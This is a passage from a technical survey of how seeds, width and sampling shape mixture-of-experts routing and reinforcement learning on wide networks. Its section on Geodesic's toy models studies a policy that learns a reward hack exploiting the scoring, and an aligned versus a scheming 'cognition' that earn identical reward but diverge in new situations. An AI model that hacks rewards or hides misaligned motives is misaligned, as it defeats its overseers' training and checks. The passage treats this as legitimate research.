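Suppose first that the layers grow wider while the number of experts stays the same. The router then turns N numbers into a fixed number of scores, as an output layer does. *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts* (Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies μP's output-layer rule to the router and its middle-layer rule to the experts. Like the output of a dense μP network, the scores start at about 1/√N, so at infinite width they all start at zero.

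A softmax router then gives every expert the weight 1/M. The experts' random parameters differ, but they affect training only through averages over each expert's neurons, which at infinite width are the same for every expert. The gradient for score rᵢ is gᵢ · (cᵢ − c̄), where cᵢ measures how the loss responds to more weight on expert i and c̄ is the weighted average of these responses. Since all the cᵢ are equal, the gradient is zero and training never changes the router. With sigmoid weights the scores can change, but all in the same way.

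In *Why Routers Freeze*, Dhir, Cevher and Vankadara use Tensor Programs to show that under μP with soft routing, the experts stay identically distributed and do not specialise. The trajectory is deterministic, as in a dense network. With softmax weights, the layer averages M interchangeable experts, which is equivalent to one dense layer with M · Nₑ neurons, and the limit is unique only because of this equivalence.

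A small example shows what the network loses. The input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is x. Two experts have the constant outputs d and −d, and the difference between their scores is wx. With softmax weights the prediction is

f(x) = d · tanh(wx/2).

If d = w = 0, as at infinite width, both gradients are zero and the prediction stays at 0. At finite width, d and w start at about 1/√N. While they are small, d changes at the rate w/2 and w at the rate d/2, so their sum grows as e^(t/2). The experts separate at about t = ln N, which is 9.2 for N = 10,000. As in the toy model with u, widening the network only delays the split. Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, finds a similar instability in a two-expert model with normally distributed inputs. Once the experts differ slightly, the router moves towards the boundary between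 the two parts of the task.

Vankadara and colleagues saw the symmetric behaviour in practice when they trained soft-routed networks to tell photographs of aeroplanes from those of cars. The wider the network, the closer the scores stayed to zero throughout training, and extra width did not reduce the loss. Training was a single pass through the images in batches of 64, roughly 160 steps, so the experiment does not rule out a later split.

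Under standard parameterization, the router's scores start at a size of about 1 and depend on the random seed at any width. Dhir and colleagues show that the scores diverge after a single step of feature learning. If two scores differ by 10, softmax gives the experts weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005. The router's gradient is proportional to the product of these weights, which is almost zero, so the router stops learning in a state that depends on its random initialization.

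### Top-K routing makes a vanishing difference matter

Now let the same network use only the higher-scoring of two experts. For a given input, the difference between the scores is about Z/√N, where Z is a random number that differs between seeds and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Soft routing responds to the size of this difference, but top-1 routing responds only to its sign:

| Width N | Typical score difference | Soft weight of the higher-scoring expert | Chance that top-1 routing selects expert 1 |
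|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5025 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.50025 | 50% |

Only the selected expert trains on the input. Under μP, one training step changes its features by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the experts differ noticeably after one step in a network of any size. In the soft-routed example, this split took a time of about ln N. Dhir and colleagues conclude that finite-width fluctuations determine which experts are selected even when the scores converge to a symmetric limit.

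Training then tends to reinforce the router's choice of expert. A gradient step moves both the router vector qᵢ and the selected expert's input weights along the token's hidden vector h. If using the expert reduced the loss, the expert's router score rises for that token and for tokens with similar hidden vectors.

Starting the router at exactly zero does not avoid the problem, because something else must then break the ties. Chen, Deng and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Mixture-of-Experts Layer in Deep Learning*, start it at zero and add an independent random number between 0 and 1 to every score at each step. If one of two experts leads by 0.01, it then wins with probability 0.51 instead of always, so a small change in score has only a small effect on average. But in a batch of 64 examples, the number each expert receives still typically differs from 32 by about 4. Widening the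 network cannot average out this noise, because it comes from the random draws for each example.

### Relabelled experts and different splits

Two runs that select different experts may still compute the same function. Swapping two experts along with their router vectors leaves the function unchanged, as does renumbering neurons. Rastegar notes that every isolated solution with M experts therefore has at least M! equivalent copies, which is 40,320 for eight experts. In the soft-routed example, expert 1 handles x = 1 in half of the seeds and x = −1 in the other half, but the learned function is the same.

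Two runs differ by more than the labels of their experts if some inputs share an expert in one run but not in the other. In a two-expert network with a random starting router, the score difference for an input with hidden vector h is (q₁ − q₂)·h, so the boundary between the experts is a randomly oriented plane. If the hidden vectors of two inputs form an angle of θ degrees, the router sends them to different experts in a fraction θ/180 of the seeds. At every width, this is about 6% for an angle of 10 degrees and 50% for a right angle. The starting split therefore differs between seeds even after the experts are matched, mainly for inputs that the network represents differently.

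Trained models keep some of this structure. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found that in five pretrained models, similarity of hidden states explains which tokens use similar experts, as expected from a linear router. Two runs with similar representations should therefore each route very similar tokens to similar experts, but this does not determine how each run divides less similar groups of tokens among its experts.

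Whether the predictions also differ depends on the task. Chen, Deng and colleagues study examples that come from several clusters, each of which needs its own simple rule. No single expert of the type they use can classify more than 87.5% of examples correctly if the misleading signals are as strong as the useful ones. They prove that a top-1 MoE network with enough experts reaches nearly 100%, and that each expert specialises in at least one cluster, with its starting weights determining which. One seed might assign three experts to the first cluster and two to the second, and another seed the reverse. Both networks would classify almost all new examples correctly, so their predictions would rarely differ.

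A different task can have several good splits that disagree on new inputs. Take the four training inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with x₁x₂ as the right answer, and two experts that can each compute any weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. A random boundary through the centre puts two neighbouring corners on each side. In half of the seeds it groups them by the sign of x₁, and in the other half by the sign of x₂. Suppose that training then moves the boundary midway between the groups:

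- If the split follows x₁, one expert learns x₂ and the other −x₂. The prediction at (1, 0.2) is 0.2.
- If the split follows x₂, one expert learns x₁ and the other −x₁. The prediction at (1, 0.2) is 1.

Both networks fit all four examples exactly, and no relabelling turns one into the other. Load balancing doesn't favour either split, because both give each expert half of the examples.

### Many experts at constant sparsity

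The randomness in which experts are chosen can average out if the number of experts also grows. Jiang and colleagues let N and M go to infinity together while keeping the share of active experts, κ = K/M, fixed. As with neurons in mean-field theory, the state of any one expert is random, but the distribution of states over all the experts follows deterministic equations.

The limit has three levels. The hidden vector h depends on averages over experts, each expert's output depends on averages over its own neurons, and both kinds of averages in turn affect training. The network's output depends on the experts only through these averages, so it is deterministic too.

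Top-K selection becomes a cut-off at a threshold q*, which Jiang and colleagues define for each input so that exactly a share κ of the experts has gᵢ + bᵢ above it. If these values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and a quarter of the experts are active, q* is 0.67. The actual cut-off varies between random draws by about 0.14 with 100 experts and 0.014 with 10,000. Experts close to the cut-off can still switch between active and inactive from seed to seed, but they make up a smaller part of the sum as the number of experts grows.

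The size of this part depends strongly on the sparsity. If the scores are independent, the number of experts above a fixed threshold has a standard deviation of √(Mκ(1 − κ)). With 2,500 of 10,000 experts active, this is 43 experts, or 1.7% of the active ones. With 8 of 256 active, as in DeepSeek-R1, it is 2.8 experts, or 35%, so the limit is a rough guide for a layer of that size.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that the output's error is of the order

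1/√N + 1/√M + 1/Nₑ + N/(NₑML) + 1/L,

where L is the number of layers. For N = 2,048 and M = 64 the first two terms are 0.02 and 0.125, so the number of experts limits the accuracy more than the width does. The constants in front of the terms also matter, and they depend on κ.

The derivation assumes that the router weights start at zero and that random starting biases make the experts different. In the experiments, however, the biases start at zero and the router weights are small, so at infinite width every expert would start with the same value of gᵢ + bᵢ, and no threshold could select exactly a share κ of them. With many experts, the tiny score differences may still have a predictable distribution, and the result would then hold, but the equations do not cover this case.

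The experimental evidence is indirect. Jiang and colleagues compared simulations with the limit only for soft routing, where the loss curves and the distribution of router scores converged as expected. They also trained language models with top-K routing at κ = 1/4 and κ = 1/12. Early in training, the loss curves of models with different widths, expert counts and expert sizes nearly coincided, but later the larger models reached lower loss. The early agreement is good evidence that the loss has a common limit, but it does not show whether two seeds make the same predictions on individual inputs.

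### Three ways of growing the layer

An MoE layer can grow in several ways, and Vankadara and colleagues derive a separate DMFT description for three of them. They find that μP alone is not enough when the number of experts grows.

The cause is that the layer's output averages over M experts. The experts' starting outputs are independent, so their average shrinks as 1/√M. Training changes all the experts' output weights according to the same error signal, so the average of these changes does not shrink as M grows. In experiments with plain SGD under μP, larger models learned later and often ended with worse results than smaller ones.

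Their alternative, the maximally scale-stable parameterization (MSSP), keeps all these parts at about the same size at every scale. It changes μP differently in each case:

| What grows | What stays fixed | Change to μP |
|---|---|---|
| Width N and expert width Nₑ | Number of experts M and active experts K | The router starts at zero, which makes little practical difference |
| N, M and K | Nₑ | The starting variance of the experts' output weights is M times larger |
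| N, Nₑ, M and K | Only their ratios | All the experts start with the same weights |

With fixed expert width, the larger variance makes each expert's starting output about √M, and averaging over M experts brings this back to about 1. If expert width also grows, the larger variance would make the gradients diverge. Giving all experts the same starting weights avoids this, because the average of M identical outputs is as large as one of them. The experts later become different because the router gives them different scores.

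With shared weights, the layer has only one random draw of expert weights, so adding neurons can average out the effect of that draw but adding experts cannot. The router vectors start large enough for the scores to have a size of about 1. With many experts, the distribution of these scores is the same for every seed, and top-K selection has a clear cut-off from the start.

Vankadara and colleagues tested MSSP on small image classifiers and on language models with up to 2,048 hidden dimensions. Performance improved with size, and the best learning rate stayed roughly the same. Top-K routing did not change how the measured quantities scaled with size. But two seeds can select different experts and still produce changes of the same size, so this finding is little evidence for or against a unique solution. The limits rest on physics-style derivations and still lack rigorous proofs. The case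 where M grows faster than K, making the layer ever sparser, is also open.

Jiang and colleagues report that learning rates do transfer under their scaling, which differs from MSSP. The two groups define a scale-independent limit differently. Both obtain deterministic equations, so their disagreement is about which limit gives the better recipe for large models.

### Why near-ties decide the outcome

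The cases above differ in how many inputs give experts nearly equal scores. If a quantity converges as N grows, every continuous function of it converges too. Top-K selection is continuous except where two scores are equal, and with a fixed number of experts, μP makes all the scores equal at initialization in the infinite-width limit.

Rastegar makes this idea precise by comparing soft and top-1 routing. The margin Δ(x) of an input is the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. A softmax with temperature τ first divides all the scores by τ, so a lower temperature puts more weight on the top expert. The other experts have a total weight of at most (M − 1) · e^(−Δ/τ). With two experts and τ = 0.01, the second expert gets a weight of 0.00005 when the margin is 0.1, but 0.27 when the margin is 0.01. Soft and top-1 routing therefore differ noticeably only for inputs with a margin of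 about τ or less.

Rastegar defines the boundary mass as the probability that the margin is less than w. If this probability is at most C · w^α for every router under consideration, and the experts and targets are bounded, the soft and hard losses differ by at most a constant times τ^α. A low temperature alone does not guarantee this, because many inputs might have even smaller margins.

By the same reasoning, if each score differs by at most δ between two training runs, both runs select the same top-1 expert for every input with a margin above 2δ. The share of inputs they route differently is therefore at most the boundary mass at 2δ. For C = α = 1 and δ = 1/√N, this bound is 2% at a width of 10,000 and 0.2% at a width of a million. In a batch of 500,000 tokens, 2% is up to 10,000 tokens routed differently, but they contribute only about 2% of the gradient. Over a fixed number of steps,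 the effect of these routing differences vanishes as the network's width grows, provided the bound on the boundary mass holds at every step.

Under μP with a fixed number of experts, the argument fails at the first step because the margins themselves are about 1/√N. Nearly every input is therefore within a few multiples of δ of a tie, however wide the network is. With many experts at constant sparsity, ties at the cut-off always exist, but each affects only one small term in a large sum.

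Near-ties also matter after training has separated the experts. Even if two runs share every random choice, a rounding error can send a nearly tied token to a different expert, with the same effect as a switch from any other cause. Rastegar's results concern the loss for given weights, so they do not bound how much later training amplifies such a switch.

### Conditions for a deterministic limit

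The table assumes, as for dense networks, a fixed number of training steps on the same sequence of batches.

| Routing | Number of experts | Starting scores at infinite width | Deterministic trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Fixed | Zero (μP) | Yes, but the experts stay identical |
| Soft | Fixed | Random, of size about 1 (standard parameterization) | No |
| Top-K | Fixed | Zero (μP) | No |
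| Top-K | Fixed | The same in every run, with few near-ties | Yes, for as long as near-ties stay rare |
| Top-K | Growing, with constant K/M | Spread out, with the same distribution in every run | Yes for averages over experts and for the network's output, by a physics-style derivation |
| Top-K | Growing, with fixed K | Any | Unknown |

In the fourth row, the designer has to remove the randomness from the routing. Averaging over a fixed number of experts cannot remove it, even if the router's margins are large, because each seed then splits the inputs clearly but differently. Fine-tuning runs from one pretrained MoE model start without this randomness because they inherit the same router and experts.

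It is less clear which limit describes training from scratch. A layer that uses 2 of 8 experts is close to the fixed-number case, so the theory gives no reason to expect two seeds to divide the tokens in the same way. Layers with hundreds of experts come closer to constant sparsity, and Vankadara and colleagues observe that recent large models are moving in that direction. But an average over 8 active experts is still noisy, and making each expert wider does not increase the number of experts being averaged.

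## Theory of reinforcement learning with wide networks

Reinforcement learning runs on a language model usually start from the same checkpoint, a saved set of pretrained weights, so they begin as the same function. They end up different mainly because each run trains on outputs that the model samples during training, rather than because of random starting weights.

### Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

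A policy π gives the probability of each action a in each state x. For a language model, the state can be a prompt and the action a complete answer. A reward function assigns each action a number r(a), and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward r̄. Most of the examples below are bandits, which are problems with a single state.

The simplest policy is a softmax with one adjustable score, or logit, per action. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give the gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of action a:

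π(a) · (r(a) − r̄).

An action's logit rises if its reward is above average, and rises faster if the action is already likely. A language model has too many possible answers to evaluate them all, so in practice the algorithm estimates this policy gradient from a few answers sampled from the current policy. It usually subtracts a baseline, such as the batch's average reward, from every reward, which changes the individual updates but not the average update.

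In RL, unlike in supervised training on a fixed dataset, the data change whenever the policy changes, and the model learns from randomly sampled answers. The average reward is also linear in the action probabilities, so if two policies both earn the highest possible reward in a bandit, every mixture of them does too. Squared error is strictly convex in the learned function, so two different functions cannot both minimize it.

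### Infinite-width limits for RL

Some RL methods learn the value of each action first. Q-learning trains a function Q(x, a) to predict the total future reward after action a in state x, assuming the best choices from then on. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount factor. The correct values solve the Bellman equation:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ · (expected value of the best action in the next state).

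For example, with one state, two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and γ = 0.5, the solution is Q = 2 for the first action and Q = 1 for the second.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2021), in *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks*, study Q-learning with a network that has one hidden layer of N units and 1/√N scaling. The learning rate shrinks like 1/N and the number of steps grows like N, so the sampling noise averages out. At infinite width, Q follows a differential equation with a fixed NTK and a random starting function, as in the supervised kernel limit. The equation's only stationary point is the Bellman solution. There are finitely many states and actions, and the data cover all of them, so if training converges, the final Q doesn't depend on the random start for any state or action.

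Proving convergence is harder, because the target for Q contains Q itself. The update treats this target as a constant even though it changes during training, so the update does not necessarily reduce any loss. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove convergence only for γ below 2/(1 + K), where K is the number of actions. That is 0.67 for two actions and 0.18 for ten, while practitioners often use values around 0.99. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the proof works for every γ up to 1. At the last step the targets are plain rewards, so learning them is ordinary regression. Once those values have converged, the targets one step earlier stop changing too, and the same argument applies to each earlier step in turn.

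The theorem assumes that a fixed policy chooses the actions, for example uniformly at random, so the policy being learned does not affect its own training data. Even a unique Q may not give a unique policy. If two actions have equal values, small finite-width errors determine which estimate is higher, as with near-ties in top-1 routing.

*Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lam, Sirignano and Wang, 2026) includes the feedback. The actor network supplies the policy's logits, and the critic network estimates the values of the current policy. Both update after every step, and the actor mixes in uniformly random actions, whose share shrinks over time. The infinite-width equations have exactly one solution for each starting point, but the starting point is still random, as for Q-learning.

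If the share of random actions shrinks slowly enough, the critic converges to the true values of the current policy, and the actor's gradient approaches zero. A zero gradient does not guarantee a good policy, since the softmax gradient also vanishes when the policy gives the best action almost no probability. To prove that the policy becomes optimal, Lam and colleagues assume that the actor keeps visiting whatever an optimal policy would visit. They acknowledge that this assumption may be impossible to verify in practice.

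Agazzi and Lu (2020), in *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, use 1/N scaling, so the features can change. They add a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. The distribution of neurons then follows a transport equation with a unique solution for each starting distribution. If that solution converges, the resulting policy is optimal for the reward plus the bonus.

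The proof adapts the Chizat–Bach argument to an objective that is not convex. Agazzi and Lu replace convexity with the assumption that the neurons together can approximate any function. In their tests, networks of 800 neurons steadily approached the optimum, at rates that differed between runs with different random rewards and starting weights.

Cohen, Hebner and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs*, study continuous-time control problems, where the task is to steer a randomly moving system so as to minimize a cost function. They divide the output by the width N raised to an exponent between ½ and 1. At infinite width, the random starting function then vanishes, but the kernel still stays fixed, and the actor and critic networks follow a single deterministic trajectory.

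Every stationary point of this limit is an optimal solution, provided that the quantity the actor minimises is stationary only at its minimum. In a test problem that violated this condition, training could settle on a worse solution, but it did not do so in a slightly modified version that met the condition. Cohen and colleagues observe reliable convergence in practice, but no one has yet proved it.

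None of these four limits contains sampling noise. The first two average it out by taking more and smaller steps as N grows, while the analyses of Agazzi and Lu and of Cohen and colleagues use exact, averaged gradients. Widening the network does not average out the noise in a run with a fixed number of updates and a fixed batch size.

### Equal rewards leave the policy undetermined

Suppose that actions A and B both earn a reward of 1 and action C earns 0. A and B might be two correct ways to solve a problem, and C a failed attempt. Once the probability of C reaches zero, the average reward is 1 and the gradient is zero for every split between A and B, so every split is a rest point.

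The final split between A and B depends on where training starts and on the algorithm. While C still has some probability, A and B have the same advantage over the average, but the gradient for each action's logit is that advantage multiplied by the action's probability. If A starts out more likely, its logit rises faster. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas et al., 2026) proves that the ratio of A's probability to B's then increases throughout training with exact gradients and very small steps.

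Natural policy gradient, a variant that adds the step size times the reward to each logit, keeps the ratio constant instead. Starting from 20% A, 10% B and 70% C, the two methods give these policies:

| Probability of C | A and B, ordinary gradient | A and B, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% and 10% | 20% and 10% |
| 10% | 75% and 15% | 60% and 30% |
| 1% | 92.5% and 6.5% | 66% and 33% |

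Both methods start from the same point and approach the highest possible reward, but they produce different policies. As in Bach's linear model, the solution depends on the algorithm and starting point as well as the objective.

With exact gradients, all runs from the same checkpoint would still follow the same path. If A and B started exactly equal, they would stay equal, just as the average u stayed at 0 in the earlier toy model.

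### Sampling breaks the tie

Now suppose the policy starts at 25% A, 25% B and 50% C, and each update samples eight answers. One run might draw three As, one B and four Cs. The usual estimate replaces each answer's probability with its share of the batch, so A's logit rises by ⅜ × ½ ≈ 0.19 times the learning rate and B's by only 0.06 times. Another run from the same checkpoint is just as likely to draw one A and three Bs. After one update, A is more probable than B in the first run and less probable in the second, so each run is more likely to repeat its imbalance in the next batch.

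In its post on toy models of initialisation effects, the research group Geodesic simulated this situation with two equally rewarded actions and one worse action. From the same symmetric start, the runs ended with very different splits between the two good actions. The splits varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate, which bring the updates closer to the exact gradient.

A Pólya urn, a much simpler process than gradient descent, illustrates how early chance events can have permanent effects. The urn starts with some red and some blue balls. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles to a value that differs each time the process is run.

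If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the standard deviation is 0.29. If it starts with 100 of each, the standard deviation is 0.035. The first draw changes the share of the drawn colour from ½ to ⅔ in the small urn, but only to 0.5025 in the large one. A large urn therefore resembles training with small steps or large batches. The average share over many urns stays at ½, so a calculation with averaged updates misses this variation between urns.

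An initial preference makes the outcome more predictable but does not determine it. An urn that starts with three red balls and one blue ball still ends with a blue majority one time in eight. If it starts with 300 red and 100 blue, this practically never happens.

In policy gradient methods, the drift also depends on failures. If all answers in a batch earn the same reward and the baseline is their average, the update is zero. The split between A and B therefore changes mainly while the model still fails often, and stops changing as failures become rare.

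Widening the network does not reduce the randomness from sampling, because two runs with identical networks still draw different batches. Using the same random numbers for sampling would make both runs draw the same batches, but that only selects one of the possible outcomes.

### Committing early to a worse action

Sampling can even make training converge to an action with a lower reward. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used natural policy gradient to train a policy on two actions with rewards 1 and 0. They set the baseline to −1, so even the action with reward 0 beat the baseline and became more likely whenever the policy sampled it. They ran training 100 times at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of runs converged to the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest.

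A baseline of −1 is a deliberately bad choice. In this problem, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 makes every update favour the better action. With three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, however, Chung and colleagues prove that the minimum-variance baseline can still lead to the second-best action, because it can fall below 0.7. A different baseline with more variance guarantees the best action. The outcome depends on how often an update pushes the policy in the wrong direction, which can't be determined from the variance alone.

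Mei, Dai and colleagues explain when a policy can get stuck on a suboptimal action. Suppose that as long as the policy keeps sampling this action, all other actions together have probability 1/t at step t. Starting from t = 2, the chance that the policy has sampled none of them by step T is 1/T, which goes to zero, so it eventually tries something else. If their combined probability is 1/t² instead, the chance never falls below ½, and the policy may keep repeating the suboptimal action forever.

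Ordinary softmax policy gradient commits to an action more slowly and reaches the best action in the long run. Natural policy gradient without a suitable baseline commits exponentially fast, so some runs fail to reach the best action however long they continue. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of algorithms that treat good and bad actions alike, an algorithm can reach the best action with certainty or converge faster than 1/t, but not both. They argue that popular methods built on natural gradients therefore need several random seeds. If each run fails independently with probability 20%, three runs all fail only 0.8% of the time.

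*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) qualifies this conclusion by showing that natural policy gradient does reach the optimum from samples if the baseline is the policy's current average reward. These results assume rewards without noise, and Mei, Dai and colleagues also assume a single best action. Choosing the run with the highest reward rules out runs that settled on worse actions, but this doesn't distinguish between two actions with equal rewards.

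### Toy models of initial behaviour

Geodesic uses the same equations to study how a language model's behaviour before RL might affect the result. In one model, a faithful attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average, because the policy can solve only 80% of the problems, and a hack that exploits the scoring always earns 1. If faithful attempts start at 10% and hacks at 1%, the exact gradient initially raises the logit for faithful attempts about eight times as fast, so the policy first learns to solve the task faithfully. Once nearly all attempts are faithful, the average reward is about 0.8. Hacks still have an advantage of 0.2, so with enough further training they replace faithful attempts.

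Sampled updates can change the order. Even from a start that leads to faithful behaviour under the exact gradient, some runs sample the hack early and learn it. The length of training therefore matters as well as the seed, and two runs that differ after a given number of updates might both end in hacking.

A second model replaces the actions with three patterns of "cognition", meaning the motives or internal processes behind an answer. One pattern usually fails the training task. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, usually succeed and have identical answer probabilities during training, but they behave differently in new situations. The mathematics is the same as for actions A, B and C. In the ordinary-gradient example, starting shares of 20% aligned and 10% misaligned would become 92.5% and 6.5%, and swapping the starting shares would swap the final ones. The training curves would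 be the same in both cases.

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models of this kind by fine-tuning them on mixtures of transcripts, and Geodesic reports that RL then produced similar dynamics. These language models are artificial examples, and Geodesic stresses that its toy models do not prove that ordinary language models behave this way. The toy models use a single task and one logit per action or pattern, while a real network shares weights between behaviours. The two patterns may also not earn exactly the same reward. Geodesic suggests that a model with a scheming motive might sometimes defect and so earn slightly less reward, in which case training would favour the honest motive even if its initial share were small.

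### What entropy and KL penalties restore

Adding τ times the entropy to the average reward makes the objective strictly concave in the action probabilities, so it has exactly one maximum. For a bandit, Agazzi and Lu give the optimal policy as

π(a) ∝ e^(r(a)/τ).

The optimal policy has the same Gibbs form as the distribution of neurons under noise, but over actions. With τ = 0.2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0 for actions A, B and C, it chooses A and B with probability 49.8% each and C with probability 0.3%. The optimal policy gives equally rewarded actions equal probability, whatever the starting policy.

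RL on language models often uses a different penalty, β times the mismatch (Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) between the policy and the checkpoint's policy π₀. The unique optimum is then

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β).

If the checkpoint gives A 20%, B 10% and C 70%, and β is 0.2, the optimum is 65.6% A, 32.8% B and 1.5% C. The KL penalty preserves the checkpoint's two-to-one ratio of A to B. An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy gives every action the same probability, and it can work poorly when there are many bad answers. With two good answers and 1,000 bad ones, an entropy bonus with τ = 0.2 leaves 77% of the probability on bad answers. A KL penalty avoids this if the checkpoint already gives most of the bad answers very low probability.

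A training run can end before it reaches the optimum, even when that optimum is unique. Mei, Dai and colleagues report that training with exact gradients and a separate logit for each action converges exponentially to the regularised optimum, but the rate can be slow. For example, with two equally rewarded actions and an entropy bonus with τ = 0.01, the difference between their logits takes 139 units of training time to halve near an even split. If one action has reached 99% probability, the difference initially shrinks 25 times more slowly relative to its size. A short run can therefore keep much of a preference that it acquired by chance early in training.

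Sampling makes it harder for the policy to return to the optimum. An action with probability 0.1% appears in only about 6% of batches of 64 answers, so most updates contain no direct information about it. With a constant step size, the policy also keeps fluctuating around the optimum. Mei, Dai and colleagues left open how regularisation affects training with sampled gradients. For networks, the penalised objective is strictly concave in the policy but not in the weights, so Agazzi and Lu still have to assume convergence.

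A KL penalty also makes the result depend on the checkpoint. Two runs from the same checkpoint have the same optimum, but runs from separately pretrained models generally do not. If the checkpoint favours an undesirable way of earning the reward, the penalty helps preserve that preference.

Both penalties depend only on the probabilities of answers to the training prompts. In Geodesic's second model, the aligned and misaligned patterns give the same answers with the same probabilities during training, so every mixture of the two has the same reward, entropy and KL divergence. The penalised objective has a unique best policy on the training prompts, but it does not determine which mixture produces that policy or how the model behaves in new situations.

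## Experiments on dense networks of different widths and seeds

The theorems do not establish how wide a real network must be before its infinite-width limit describes it well. Experimenters have studied this by training one architecture at several widths, which tests whether the networks approach a common limit. They have also repeated a training recipe with different seeds, which measures how much the results vary in total but does not identify the cause. Finally, they have changed a single weight in an otherwise identical run to see how strongly training amplifies a tiny difference.

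### One task at growing widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran the main test of the feature-learning limit in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained image classifiers and transformers (the architecture behind current language models) with μP and changed only the width. They trained most networks on each example only once, so those networks could not memorise the data.

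Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so the widest one served as a stand-in. Vyas and colleagues also checked that the gap between successive widths kept shrinking. The width needed for nearly consistent results depended on the difficulty of the task:

| Data | Length of training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet, a large set of photographs | Four passes, with heavy random alterations | About 512 |
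| Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles | One pass | About 4,000 |

These are realistic sizes, since the language model GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

The wide networks also assigned nearly the same logit to the correct answer on individual test inputs. Their feature kernels matched, as did the transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on the others. Early in training on CIFAR-5m, even the small jumps in the loss caused by individual batches coincided across widths, as the theory predicts for networks that see the same batches.

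Networks of different widths necessarily start from different random weights, so this agreement is also evidence that different seeds give similar results. Vyas and colleagues did not find the same agreement under NTK scaling.

On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, networks of different widths agreed at first, but narrow ones fell behind wider ones as training went on. The wider a network was, the longer it took to fall behind. This is consistent with the theorems for a fixed training time.

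### Variance and bias

Vyas and colleagues split a narrow network's disadvantage into two parts by averaging the logits of many networks with different seeds. The variance is the improvement from this averaging, or ensembling. The bias is the gap that remains between the ensemble and the infinite-width network. For example, if a narrow network has a loss of 3.30, an ensemble of such networks 3.26 and a very wide network 3.10, the variance is 0.04 and the bias is 0.16.

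In the experiments with fresh data, the bias of narrow networks was much larger than their variance across seeds, so one wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrow ones. Most of the narrow networks' shortfall is therefore the same for every seed, so close agreement between seeds does not show that a network is near its infinite-width limit.

The kernel limit suggests that narrow networks have this bias because they learn more of the target function slowly. Vyas and colleagues found that the kernels of narrow and wide networks have almost the same eigenvalues, but that in narrow networks more of the target function lies in components with small eigenvalues, which training corrects slowly. Suppose that fast components shrink at rate 1 and slow ones at rate 0.1, and that the slow ones carry 10% of the squared error in a wide network and 20% in a narrow one. At time 5, about 4% of the squared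 error remains in the wide network and 7% in the narrow one. Ensembling does not reduce this bias, because the narrow network's kernel is worse on average across seeds.

After longer training, the loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 closely followed a power law in the width N, C · N^(−β) + D. The 1/N theory, which treats the effects of finite width as small corrections to the infinite-width limit, predicts β = 1 for every task. The fitted exponents differed between the tasks and were far from 1, so the theory no longer describes these networks late in training. The exponents were still clearly above zero, which supports the existence of a limit.

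### Repeated data

When networks of different widths trained many times on the same 200,000 images, their training losses did not converge. Neither the bias nor the variance of the training loss vanished at the largest widths tested. Vyas and colleagues compared these losses on a logarithmic scale, which makes differences between tiny losses visible. On test images, the bias and variance still shrank towards zero as the width grew.

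The pattern broke down further when half of the labels in a set of 50,000 images were noisy. Test results then differed considerably between widths, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. This happened because networks that train repeatedly on the same data overfit: they eventually fit the individual examples, including the wrong labels, whereas fresh examples would soon correct anything a network had learned from the peculiarities of one example.

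Language models show a similar contrast. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens and tuned the number of passes over it, settling on 16 for models with 300 million parameters. From fitted curves, they estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 for a single model as its size grows without bound, and 3.34 for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models as more are added. An ensemble of three already had a loss below 3.43.

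With fresh data, Vyas and colleagues had found the opposite, that one wide network beats many narrow ones. When data are scarce, ensembling evidently removes errors that making the network larger does not. Kim and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of width, though, because they did not use μP and their models also differed in depth.

### Larger models that train for longer

Vyas and colleagues caution that they kept training time fixed as they increased width. Developers usually train larger models on more data, often in the proportion that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Later studies also increase model size and data together, but they compare only loss curves.

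*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that the loss curves of models of different sizes fell onto a single curve after rescaling. The remaining differences between sizes were smaller than the noise between seeds at one size. The collapse failed when the models did not use μP, even at small sizes where the final losses were virtually identical. The whole curve is therefore a more sensitive test of consistent training than the final loss.

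*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) extends the result to large language models under μP. The learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the timescale over which the influence of old optimizer updates decays have to stay the same across model sizes. *Abra* (2026) also reports a collapse for image generators. After the first 15% of training, the deviation between sizes stayed at or below the noise between seeds.

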